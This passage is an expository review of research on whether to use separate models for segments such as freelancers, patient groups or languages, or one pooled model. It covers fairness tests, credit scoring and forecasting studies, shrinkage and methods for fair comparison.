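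A single formula could also account for freelancers with several payers if it had an extra column for that combination. A decision tree or neural network can find such a combination on its own, so simple models have the most to gain from segmentation.

*Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) defines the "cost of coupling" as the most accuracy that a single model can lose, across all possible datasets, compared with a separate model of the same type for each group. For linear classifiers, this cost is at least 25 percentage points. A loss of that size occurs when a dataset has two yes-or-no features, one of which is the group, and the right answer is "yes" when exactly one feature is "yes". If the four combinations are equally common, a single straight line classifies at most three of them correctly, while a separate line for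 each group classifies all four correctly. The cost is also at least 25 percentage points for decision trees of limited size. Because this is a worst case, the loss on real datasets may be far smaller.

### Segmented linear models against non-linear ones

Breed and Verster (2017), in *The benefits of segmentation*, tested whether segmented linear models can perform as well as more flexible ones. They segmented each of six datasets in three ways: by grouping similar cases, by using a decision tree to find segments with different outcomes, and by a hybrid of the two. They fitted a logistic regression in each segment and compared the results with those of five non-linear methods trained on the unsegmented data. The scores are Gini coefficients on held-back data. A Gini coefficient is twice the AUC minus one, so random guessing scores 0% and a perfect model scores 100%.

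| Dataset | Best segmented linear model | Gradient boosting | Best non-linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to a South African bank's loan offer | 33.7% | 35.3% | 35.3% (gradient boosting) |
| Protein structures | 70.4% | 57.9% | 80.3% (nearest neighbours) |
| Credit applications | 70.9% | 54.0% | 72.2% (neural network) |
| Wine quality | 67.2% | 63.3% | 66.6% (neural network) |
| Chess endgames | 88.3% | 87.3% | 93.3% (decision tree) |
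| Insurance claims | 15.2% | 12.9% | 12.9% (gradient boosting) |

A non-linear method came first on four of the six datasets, but a different one each time. The three segmented models were more consistent, with average ranks of 2.8, 3.0 and 3.7 among the eight methods. The next best was gradient boosting, at 4.2.

That consistency may be largely due to how the researchers set up the comparison. They ran the non-linear methods mostly on the software's default settings. The neural network scored 0% on the loan offers and 25% on the chess endgames, which suggests poor settings more than a limit of neural networks. The published tables also leave out logistic regression without segments, so readers can't tell how much the segments added. Idbenjra, Coussement and De Caigny (2024), in *Investigating the beneficial impact of segmentation-based modelling for credit scoring*, likewise found a segmented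 logistic regression competitive with non-linear methods.

### Decoupled classifiers

Separate models raise a problem that a lender with one model can ignore. If each model minimises its own errors, the lender may end up accepting very different numbers of people from each group. Dwork and colleagues let the developer decide how much that matters:

1. Divide the training data by group.
2. For each group, train several candidate models that accept different numbers of people. For each number, keep the most accurate candidate.
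3. List every combination of one candidate per group, and calculate a joint loss for each.
4. Use the combination with the lowest joint loss.

The developer chooses the joint loss. One option for two groups is

joint loss = λ × error rate + (1 − λ) × difference in acceptances

where the difference is a share of all applicants and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Suppose there are 100 applicants in each group. Group A's candidates accept 40 people with 10 errors or 50 with 14. Group B's accept 20 with 10 errors or 40 with 16.

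| Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Error rate | Difference in acceptances | Joint loss, λ = 1 | Joint loss, λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 10% | 10% | **10%** | 10% |
| 40 | 40 | 13% | 0% | 13% | **6.5%** |
| 50 | 20 | 12% | 15% | 12% | 13.5% |
| 50 | 40 | 15% | 5% | 15% | 10% |

A developer who cares only about accuracy (λ = 1) accepts 40 from one group and 20 from the other. A developer who gives equality and accuracy the same weight accepts 40 from each group, which lowers accuracy by three points.

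Keeping only the most accurate candidates is safe if extra errors in a group never lower the joint loss while acceptances stay the same. Some fairness measures violate this condition. For example, a loss might weight the sum of two groups' error rates by 0.3 and the difference between them by 0.7. With error rates of 10% and 20%, the loss is 16 points. If the first group's error rate rises to 20%, the loss falls to 12, although nobody is better off. Dwork and colleagues compare this to a teacher who deliberately teaches the stronger pupils badly so that the whole class performs equally.

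Small groups need help from other people's data. In step 2, the method can therefore train each group's candidates on everyone, with a lower weight on outsiders:

minimise (errors on the group) + θ × (errors on everyone else)

Each group's model gives its own cases a weight of 1 and all other cases a weight of θ. At θ = 0 the models are fully separate, and at θ = 1 they all train on the same data with the same weights. With 50 cases from the group, 950 others and θ = 0.05, the other cases have a total weight of 47.5, about the same as the group's 50. The developer chooses a point between separate and pooled training by trying several values of θ and keeping the one that works best on held-back cases.

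Dwork and colleagues tested this with linear regression on 47 public datasets. The datasets had no sensitive attributes, so the researchers used an arbitrary yes-or-no feature to define the groups. Their method lowered the loss on many datasets and raised it on far fewer. But when separate models were trained without data from other groups, a single model that knew each case's group did significantly better on a number of datasets. The data from other groups therefore seem to matter a good deal to the method's results.

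They also trained image classifiers to recognise suits, using photographs of 462 men and 44 women wearing them. Unlike the separate classifiers, the pooled classifier had a woman in a tuxedo among its top ten women, perhaps because it had learned what men's suits look like. But both approaches were 94.5% accurate, and the researchers present the case only as an anecdote.

### The no-harm and no-envy tests

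A split that lowers average error can still leave a group worse off. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, propose two conditions that separate models should meet. Here, R_g is a model's error rate on new cases from group g, h_g is the group's own model, and h₀ is a pooled model that ignores groups.

No harm: R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀) for every group g

No envy: R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_k) for every pair of groups g and k

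If both conditions hold, members of a group have no reason to hide or misstate their membership, because reporting it truthfully gives them the most accurate predictions on average. Individuals can still get less accurate predictions by doing so, since the conditions concern group averages.

These conditions differ from requiring equal accuracy. Ustun and colleagues construct an example with two groups, A and B, that have opposite relations between inputs and labels. Group A is very slightly larger. A single model trained on both groups is wrong on 33% of A and 67% of B. A model forced to be equally accurate on both is wrong on 50% of each. Separate models are wrong on 33% of each, so both groups do at least as well as under either alternative.

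Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, apply the same conditions to any model that uses group membership. The check requires training only one extra model, without the group information. In one example, a logistic regression used to screen for sleep apnoea received sex and age group as extra inputs. The table shows training error, but they found the same kind of harm on test data.

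| Group | Patients | Error without group inputs | Error with group inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| All | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Average accuracy improved by one point, but predictions for young men and older women got worse. This may be because such a formula adds separate adjustments for sex and age. If young men and older women have a high risk but young women have a low one, a formula that raises the score for being young and for being female will overestimate the risk for young women.

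Fully separate models avoid that fault, but they also failed in some cases. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained one logistic regression per group on six clinical datasets. The table shows the fall in test error, in percentage points, compared with a model that did not use group membership.

| Dataset | Patients | Groups | Average gain | Best group's gain | Worst group's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
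| Sleep apnoea | 1,152 | 6 | 7.0 | 21.7 | −7.8 |
| Cardiac care (eICU) | 1,341 | 4 | −0.9 | 13.0 | −8.6 |
| Cardiac care (MIMIC) | 5,289 | 4 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Coronary disease | 181 | 4 | 2.6 | 10.6 | −8.4 |
| Intensive-care deaths | 25,366 | 6 | 3.2 | 20.8 | −0.6 |
| Intensive-care severity score | 7,797 | 4 | 0.4 | 3.5 | −23.3 |

Five of the six averages improved, and on the two MIMIC datasets hardly any group did worse. In the last row, where HIV status and age define the groups, the average barely changed, but one group's error rose by 23 points.

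Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest giving each group whichever model works best for it: a pooled model, a model that takes group membership as an input, or a separate model. In data on 2,066 patients with kidney injury, the error rate for Black women was worse than guessing, and a separate model cut it by more than 30 percentage points. However, the gain will look too large if a developer uses the same test patients to choose the model and to measure the gain.

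Ustun and colleagues automate a similar search with a procedure that starts with a pooled model, splits it by one attribute at a time, and discards any set of models that fails a test on held-out data. It might end with one model for young men, one for older men and one for all women. On five datasets, separate logistic regressions for every group failed five comparisons in total, while the best version of the procedure failed none. That version kept nine models for the 12 groups in a census dataset, but only two for the six groups in the sleep apnoea data.

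### Why small groups pass too easily

"Failed none" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a split passes the tests unless the data show that it does harm. Ustun and colleagues use McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where one model is right and the other wrong. Suppose the held-back data include 50 people from a group. Only the pooled model is right on seven of them, and only the separate model is right on three, so the separate model's error rate is eight percentage points higher. But if the two models were equally good, a result at least this favorable to the pooled model would occur 17% of the time, so the split passes at a 10% significance level.

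Correcting for multiple comparisons makes it even easier for a split to pass. Nine models for 12 groups require 108 comparisons, so the usual correction lowers the threshold for each from 10% to about 0.09%. The split would pass even if all ten disagreements went against the separate model, because equally good models would produce that result 0.098% of the time, which is just above the threshold.

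Ustun and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping the pooled model unless the data show that a group gains from the split. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) takes that approach and tests whether every group improves by at least a chosen amount. With 4,000 people, however, splitting by five yes-or-no attributes leaves an average of 125 people in each group, and splitting by ten leaves about four. For many groups, Suriyakumar and colleagues could establish neither a gain nor a harm. In such cases they suggest not asking for sensitive information, because nobody can show that it helps.

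### Objections to using group membership

Separate models for men and women are more controversial than separate models for new and existing customers. Dwork and colleagues note that some jurisdictions prohibit using different methods, or even different weights, for members of protected groups in tasks such as hiring. They add that a developer could choose a joint loss to discriminate, that group membership is often ambiguous, and that there is no rule for how finely to divide people.

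Ustun and colleagues reply that the right standard depends on what the model is used for. In hiring or sentencing, treating groups differently can itself be wrong, so equal treatment is a sensible aim. In medicine, doctors have a duty to do their best for each patient and to do no harm, and a less accurate diagnosis helps nobody. This distinction is reasonable, although it assumes that every group benefits from accuracy. Lending doesn't fit clearly into either category, because a more accurate model may refuse more members of a group.

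Whether to use race as a model input is a difficult question even in medicine. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that race may stand in for living conditions and that, if so, including it makes social differences look like fixed facts about people and draws attention away from their causes. They would include race only where there is evidence of a gain. Hospitals would still need to record it to check for gaps between groups. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) seeks separate models that harm no group, without using sensitive attributes.

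### Neural classification trees

Developers can also let a model's own mistakes define the segments. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, do this with image networks they call neural classification trees:

1. Train a network briefly, for one to three passes through the data, with one output per class.
2. Within each class, send the images it gets right to an easy branch and its mistakes to a hard branch.
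3. Train the network again with one output per branch. On Waterbirds, where backgrounds are misleading, the four outputs are easy landbird, hard landbird, easy waterbird and hard waterbird.
4. For a new image, find the branch with the highest score and answer with its class.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 splits the branches again. The branches share most of the network, so they are less separate than a lender's scorecards.

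The method relies on networks learning shortcuts first. Let ρ be the share of training images whose background matches the label, and ε the share on which the briefly trained network departs from the background. Then

minority share of the errors = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

In a set of 10,000 images with ρ at 95% and ε at 2%, 9,500 images have the usual background and 500 do not. The network is wrong on 2% of the first group (190 images) and 98% of the second (490 images), so minority images are 5% of the data but 72% of the errors. This result is sensitive to ε, the rate at which the network departs from the background. If ε is 5%, each group contributes 475 errors and the minority share drops to half. Mislabelled images also end up in the hard branch, a weakness shared with Just Train Twice.

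In tests, the hard landbird branch received 82% of landbirds on water, and the hard blond branch received 73% of blond men in CelebA. A hard branch can still contain mostly majority cases. After another split of the CelebA tree, one hard branch received 60% of blond men and 14% of blond women. The training set has about 16 times as many blond women as blond men, so at those rates the branch would hold nearly four blond women for every blond man.

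The table compares ExMap's worst-group accuracy with that of other methods. ExMap groups images by the regions a network relies on, then retrains the network's final layer on balanced groups. In one digit test, each class has a misleading colour, and in the other, the digit 8 is rare.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits | Rare digit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 63.3% | 40.3% | 0.0% | 93.9% |
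| Neural classification tree | None | 88.0% | 86.1% | 72.9% | 93.7% |
| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% | not tested | 96.7% |
| Just Train Twice | To choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 74.5% | 92.2% |
| Final layer retrained | In held-back data | 92.1% | 86.9% | not tested | 97.1% |
| Group DRO | In training and to choose settings | 90.7% | 89.3% | 78.5% | 96.8% |

Without using any group labels, the trees did far better than ordinary training wherever there was a strong shortcut. They were no better on the rare digit 8, which ordinary networks already learn well. On a fifth benchmark, of skin lesions, the tree had the highest AUC, but its lead over ordinary training was negligible (0.959 against 0.957). Reweighting methods matched or beat the trees on most of the benchmarks, though usually with the help of some group labels. The trees also reduced average accuracy, from 97.3% to 92.8% on Waterbirds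 and from 95.7% to 88.4% on CelebA. Many of the competing figures come from earlier papers, so differences of a few points may be due to the set-up.

How much the separate branches contribute is also unclear. The training gives extra weight to small branches or evens out their sizes, which is a form of reweighting. When the researchers froze the shared part of the network and trained only the branches, worst-group accuracy was 42% on Waterbirds and 45% on CelebA, so most of the improvement depends on retraining the shared part. A fairer test of separation would give a network with one output per class the same weights and the same training.

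### When separation lowers the worst segment's error

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues offer a theorem in favour of separate models. It compares the best single classifier with a pair of specialists, each the best for its own segment, by the error on whichever segment fares worse. The general proof shows only that the specialists' error is no higher than the single classifier's. The theorem states that it is strictly lower whenever the two specialists differ, but a small example shows that the errors can be equal even then. *To Split or Not to Split* (2020) makes a similar comparison for known groups and calls the difference in error the benefit of splitting.

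| Classifier | Error on the easy segment | Error on the hard segment |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the easy segment | 5% | 30% |
| Best for the hard segment | 8% | 10% |

The specialists differ, and together their worst error is 10%, but the hard segment's specialist has the same worst error when used alone on everyone. Using separate models lowers the easy segment's error by three points and leaves the hard segment's error unchanged. The margin is positive only if every classifier used alone on both segments has an error above 10% on at least one of them.

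The researchers do prove a positive margin in one case. Each image has two measurements, one of the bird and one of the background, both with bell-curve noise. Their averages are μ_c and μ_s units from zero, in the direction of one class or the other. In easy images the background points to the right class, and in hard images to the wrong one. With Φ(x) as the share of a standard bell curve below x, the margin for linear classifiers is

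Φ(−μ_c) − Φ(−√(μ_s² + μ_c²))

With μ_c = 1 and μ_s = 2, the best single classifier ignores the background and is wrong on 15.9% of each segment. Each specialist is wrong on only 1.3% of its own segment, which is 14.6 points lower. The single classifier loses this much accuracy because the rule that works best on one segment fails on the other, where each specialist is wrong on about 91% of the images.

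Getting that margin requires knowing which specialist to use. An image is easy if its background matches its class, so identifying its segment requires knowing the class the model is trying to predict. Suppose easy and hard images are equally common. The background then carries no information about the class, so any method that uses only the two measurements is wrong on at least 15.9% of images overall, and on at least that share of one segment. Changing the mix of segments does not change a method's error within each, so the limit on the worse segment holds for any mix. A neural classification tree chooses its branch from the image alone, so it is also subject to this limit, although the researchers state that separate branches remove the gap. A lender knows whether an applicant is a freelancer before calculating a score, so it can get the full benefit of separate models.

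## The case for one pooled model

A lender may have only a few hundred loans to freelancers, and a separate model trained on so few cases will fit many chance patterns. The argument for one pooled model is that much of what predicts default is the same for everyone, so employees' records also improve predictions for freelancers. Where the segments differ, a flexible model such as a neural network can learn the differences itself.

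### When other segments' cases help

The trade-off is easiest to see when the task is to estimate a segment's average. Suppose individual values have a variance of 100, and there are 50 cases from the segment and 950 from elsewhere. The true averages of the two populations differ by d. For any estimate,

expected squared error = bias² + variance

The average of the segment's own 50 cases has no bias and a variance of 100/50, so its expected squared error is 2. The average of all 1,000 cases has a variance of only 0.1, but 95% of those cases come from elsewhere, which gives it a bias of 0.95d. Pooling therefore wins if

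(0.95d)² + 0.1 < 2

which means that d must be below about 1.45.

With 500 cases from the segment, the separate estimate's error falls to 0.2. Outside cases are now 950 of 1,450, or 65.5%, so pooling wins only if

(0.655d)² + 0.069 < 0.2

and d must be below about 0.55.

For n cases from the segment, m from elsewhere and a variance of σ², both results follow from one rule:

pooling wins if d² < σ²(1/n + 1/m)

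The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the difference between the two observed averages. Pooling is therefore better when the true difference is smaller than the typical error in measuring it. When the true difference is near the limit, a developer can't tell from the same data which choice is right. Adding cases from outside the segment hardly changes the limit. With 50 cases from the segment and unlimited cases from elsewhere, the limit is still 1.41.

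This calculation uses one estimate for both populations. A flexible pooled model can estimate each separately, which reduces the bias, but it needs enough data to learn the difference. The bias can still be harmful when the outside data are very different, as when hospitals added records from dissimilar hospitals.

### Scorecards with and without segments

Bijak and Thomas (2012), in *Does segmentation always improve model performance in credit scoring?*, compared logistic regression with and without segments, a comparison missing from Breed and Verster's tables. They used data on 7,835 loan applicants at a British bank, 39,858 customers of another British bank, and 186,574 people in a European credit bureau's records.

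The researchers tried three ways to choose the segments. CART and CHAID each grow a decision tree that divides borrowers into groups with different default rates, and the researchers then fitted a logistic regression in each branch. LOTUS chooses the splits and fits the regressions together, so it can separate borrowers whose defaults follow different patterns. The table shows Gini coefficients on held-out data.

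| Data | One scorecard | CART | CHAID | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | 39.7% | 35.9% | 35.1% | 38.6% |
| Second bank | 63.5% | 61.8% | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| Credit bureau | 80.7% | 80.8% | 80.5% | 80.3% |

Segmentation gave no meaningful improvement on any dataset. On the first bank's training data, the segmented models had Gini coefficients of 52% to 53%, against 50% for the pooled model. They lost that lead on new applicants, as one would expect if the extra scorecards had fitted chance patterns.

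The trees did separate risky borrowers from safe ones. On the credit bureau's training data, a tree alone had a Gini coefficient of up to 63%. But once a tree has sorted borrowers by risk, those in each branch resemble one another, so there are fewer differences for the branch's scorecard to use in ranking them.

Bijak and Thomas also built an artificial dataset on which segmentation should outperform a single model. One variable raised the risk of default in one group and lowered it in the other, like the number of payers in the freelancer example. LOTUS scored 63% and a single scorecard 47%. CART and CHAID scored only 52%, because they split borrowers by default rate and left people for whom the variable had opposite effects in the same branch. Segments that differ in risk therefore don't necessarily need separate models.

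The researchers doubt that such reversals are common in lending, or that one reversed variable would matter much in a scorecard with ten or more variables. Their evidence comes from only three datasets. The bank loans date from the 1990s, the first bank's held-back sample had only about 350 defaulters, and they give no margins of error. Still, their advice to build a single scorecard for comparison is sound, and they report that banks commonly skip this step because they consider it a waste of time.

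### A 2026 test with flexible models

Pieters (2026) repeated the comparison with modern methods in a master's dissertation, *Evaluating machine learning models for credit risk prediction across retail segments*. The data were 79,130 loans across three products from one South African lender. Pieters used AutoGluon, software that trains many kinds of model and combines them, once on all the loans and once on each product. The pooled model did not receive the product label.

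| Product | Share of loans | Default rate against the average | Held-back loans | AUC, separate | AUC, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.9% | 14% higher | 1,675 | 0.742 | 0.821 |
| B | 14.0% | 23% lower | 3,311 | 0.783 | 0.816 |
| C | 79.1% | 3% higher | 18,607 | 0.772 | 0.777 |
| All | 100% | | 23,593 | 0.772 | 0.785 |

The smallest and riskiest product gained the most from pooling and the largest barely gained, which fits the bias and variance calculation. Product A's own model was trained on only 3,254 loans.

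The study used one random split and gave no confidence intervals. The lender's default rate is confidential, but if 15% of Product A's held-out loans defaulted, each of its two AUCs would have a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points. Chance would then be unlikely to explain an eight-point gap, but it could easily explain the 0.4-point gap for Product C.

A more serious concern is that some of the pooled model's lead may come from its larger collection of models. Every run had the same time limit, but AutoGluon's results list 76 models for the pooled run, 19 for Product A and 9 for Product B. Pieters also notes that product managers would have to rescale the pooled scores to suit their own strategies. The result is a good reason for other lenders to run the same test, but it covers only three products from one lender, so it can't replace their own tests.

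### Why pooling works in forecasting

A retailer with thousands of products faces the same choice for each one, because each product has its own sales history. Forecasters call a model fitted to one series "local" and a model trained on all the series together "global".

Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, explain why global models often win even when the series seem unrelated. Their argument counts the options a method can choose from, since a method with more options has more chances to fit noise. Suppose there are K independent series, each with the equivalent of N independent observations, and errors range from 0 to 1. If the method can choose from M possibilities, then with 95% probability

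average error on new data < average training error + √[(ln M + ln 40) / (2NK)]

If a forecaster picks one of 1,000 possible models for each of 100 series, there are 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, possible combinations. With 50 observations per series, the square-root term in the generalization bound is 0.26. For one shared model picked from the same 1,000, the term is 0.03, and even for one picked from 10³⁰ possibilities it is only 0.09. A global model can therefore be far more complex than any single local model and still overfit less than all the local models together.

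The bound has two limitations for unusual segments. Local models usually have lower training error, which can outweigh their larger second term. The bound also applies only to the average over all the series. Montero-Manso and Hyndman show that for a single series, a local model with the same options has the better guarantee.

They also prove that a single function can reproduce any set of local forecasts, because each series' full history identifies it. In ordinary prediction, the inputs are not guaranteed to identify the segment. If the segment isn't one of the inputs, even a very flexible pooled model gives the same answer for an employee and a freelancer whose inputs are identical.

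The researchers' results on the M4 competition data illustrate the value of that information. M4 has 100,000 series from many fields, measured at intervals from hourly to yearly. The error below is relative to a simple benchmark forecast, and lower is better.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Best of three local methods | 0.762 |
| One global linear model | 0.928 |
| One global neural network | 0.815 |
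| One neural network per measurement interval | 0.763 |
| One global network told the interval and other features | 0.760 |

The global network did much worse than the local models when it was trained on the pooled data alone. Once it also had information that distinguished the kinds of series, it matched them, even though the data was still pooled.

### Later forecasting tests

Most forecasting studies now include at least one global model as a benchmark, according to *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025). In *Intermittent time series forecasting* (2026), Damato, Rubattu and colleagues compared global and local models on more than 40,000 sales series for products that often sell nothing in a period. TiDE, a fairly simple global network, generally beat the local models on all five datasets. Larger global networks were slower and less accurate.

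The exceptions came mostly from an unusual dataset of British Royal Air Force spare parts, for which demand is sparse with occasional large spikes. The past distribution of each part's own demand gave the best forecasts on several measures.

How well pooling works also depends on the kind of model. In *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting*, Ahmadi, Zareipour and Leung (2025) found that global models based on decision trees or similar methods consistently beat local ones at forecasting electricity demand in Alberta. Linear models and neural networks often did well only after the researchers had grouped similar series together. A tree predicts by averaging similar past cases, which probably makes it easier to keep unlike series apart.

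In river forecasting, too, whether pooling helps depends on the type of model. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, studied 531 American river basins. Traditional hydrological models predicted river flow better when fitted to each basin separately. LSTMs, neural networks with a form of memory, did better when trained on all the basins together.

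Pooling was especially useful for floods. An LSTM of this design cannot predict flows above a certain limit, which depends on its training data. In the test years, more than 6,000 measured flows exceeded the limit of the basin's own model, but only 10 exceeded the pooled model's limit. A flood that is unprecedented in one basin may be ordinary in another, just as Dubai's record rain had precedents elsewhere.

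Models trained on groups of similar basins did better than models trained on random groups of the same size, but on average no grouping beat the full pool. The pooled model was not the best in every basin, and Kratzert and colleagues could not reliably predict the exceptions from either accuracy in earlier years or the basins' characteristics.

### Languages and limited capacity

A multilingual model fits every language into one set of parameters. According to the usual account, languages with little data benefit from being pooled with related languages until the model runs short of capacity. Researchers call the loss from adding more languages the "curse of multilinguality".

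Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, used 774 training runs to measure how adding languages affects a model. With model size and the total amount of text fixed, a model trained on several languages did worse on each one than a model trained on that language alone, but the gap was smaller for larger models. Some of the gap comes from the fixed total, since every added language leaves less text for the others.

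They also trained models on pairs of languages to see whether the second language helped with the first. A score of 0 means it had no effect. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so a second language usually did some harm. Closely related languages such as Spanish and Catalan helped each other. Urdu and Pashto, which have little data, did badly with every partner.

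Other recent work also suggests that model capacity is a limit. In *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers translation for 1,600 languages, the smallest version of a model fell furthest behind the larger ones on the hardest languages. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) estimates that doubling a model's size helps about as much as doubling a language's data four times. This limit may not be fundamental. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that, in principle, the capacity of a model's internal representation needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages.

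In two tests from late 2026, the smallest languages did not reliably gain from pooling. *MGhana-ST* (2026) compared separate and pooled models that translate speech in four Ghanaian language varieties. Pooling made no clear difference for Ga and Twi. It lowered the score for Ewe from 15.5 to 8.5, on a scale where higher is better, and the score for Fante from 47.6 to 42.5. Fante had the least training data, at 1.6 hours. Ewe was the least related to the other varieties, and its data came from a different source.

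*Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) trained Qwen3-ASR, a speech recogniser with 0.6 billion parameters, on 50 languages, first one at a time and then together. Training on one language gave an error 2.8 points lower on average than pooled training, and only eight languages did better in the pool. The seven languages with fewer than 500 recordings also did better alone. But because the recogniser was already pretrained, the experiment compares two ways of adapting a shared model. It does not show that a model trained from scratch on 500 recordings would work well.

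A smaller pool of related languages may work better than a very broad one. *NE-BERT* (2026) describes a model for nine languages of north-east India. The model predicted text in the languages with the least data much better than broader models did. Its method of splitting words into pieces was also designed for these languages, which may explain part of the advantage.

### Partial pooling

Decoupled classifiers can use other groups' cases at a lower weight. Partial pooling, or shrinkage, is another compromise, which moves each segment's estimate towards the overall average:

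estimate = w × segment's own average + (1 − w) × overall average

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ² is the variance of the true segment averages around the overall average, and σ²/n is the sampling variance of the segment's own average. This value of w minimises the expected squared error, w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ².

Suppose τ² is 4, σ² is 100 and the overall average is 60. A segment's own cases average 66.

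| Cases in the segment | Weight on its own average | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 61.0 |
| 50 | 67% | 64.0 |
| 500 | 95% | 65.7 |

With 50 cases, shrinkage has an expected squared error of 1.3, compared with 2 for the segment's own average and 4 for the overall average. These figures are averages over many segments, and shrinkage can make the estimate for an unusual segment worse. If a segment's true average is 6 away from the overall one, shrinkage has an expected squared error of 4.9, more than twice the 2 from using the segment's own average. In this example, shrinkage does harm once a segment's true average is more than about 3.2 from the overall average. The developer also needs a fair number of segments to estimate τ², so the method suits 50 hospitals better than two.

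### Shared models with specialised parts

The same compromise is possible inside a larger model. One design trains most of a network on data from all segments and gives each segment its own final layers. Another gives each segment a short list of numbers, called an embedding, which the shared network uses as an extra input. *Basin2Vec* (2026) does this for river basins. Its embeddings improved forecasts for basins absent from the training data, including those with the least accurate forecasts.

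A mixture of experts has several sub-models and a router, which decides how much weight each one gets for a given case:

prediction = g₁(x) × f₁(x) + … + g_K(x) × f_K(x)

The f's are the experts' predictions and the g's are the router's weights, which add up to 1. In the freelancer example, an expert on employees predicts a 15% default rate for someone with several payers, and an expert on freelancers predicts 5%. If the router gives the freelancer expert a weight of 90%, the combined prediction is 6%.

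Training adjusts the router and the experts together, so nobody has to define the segments. But the experts may specialise in something other than the segments the developer cares about, and an expert that receives few cases learns little. Like a neural classification tree, a router cannot identify a segment that the inputs do not reveal.

A developer can also fine-tune a pooled model on one segment. Stopping early keeps the model close to the pooled one, much as shrinkage keeps an estimate close to the overall average. Kratzert and colleagues recommend pooling first and then fine-tuning for rivers, and this approach worked for the single-language speech models.

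Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. Ahmadi and colleagues cite research on electricity demand in which it usually but not always helped, and they warn that fine-tuning depends heavily on the quality of the local data. *AIFL* (2026) describes a global river model that researchers fine-tuned on a new source of weather data rather than on one segment. The worst forecasts improved greatly, but accuracy fell noticeably in 22.7% of basins.

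### How to compare the options fairly

Many published comparisons favour one side by accident. A developer can avoid the main problems as follows:

1. Set aside test cases before any training, and test every model on the same ones. If the model will predict future cases, use the most recent cases for the test.
2. Give the pooled model the segment label, where the law allows it, and use a type of model flexible enough to benefit from it. Include at least one design in between, such as a fine-tuned pooled model.
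3. Spend equal effort on tuning. Kratzert and colleagues tuned the LSTM settings separately for each of the 531 basins, so their single-basin models were serious competitors.
4. Decide what "equal training" means. *Double Trouble* (2026), which compares English-only and bilingual models, runs the comparison both ways. In one version, both models get the same amount of English, and the bilingual model gets the second language on top. In the other, both get the same total, so the bilingual model sees half as much English. For a segment with a fixed supply of data, the first version is usually closer to the real choice.
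5. Train each model several times from different random starting points, because a single run may be lucky.
6. Report the difference between the models for each segment, with a margin of error.

As in McNemar's test, the margin should come from the cases on which the models disagree. Suppose a segment has 400 test cases. Only the pooled model is right on 30 of them, and only the separate model is right on 18, so the pooled model is 3 points more accurate. With b and c for these two counts and n for the number of test cases, the standard error of the difference is

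√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The pooled model leads by 3.0 points, with a standard error of 1.7 points and a 95% margin of 3.4 points either way. It could be anywhere from 0.4 points worse to 6.4 points better. With 1,600 test cases and the same proportions, the margin would be 1.7 points, which is smaller than the lead.
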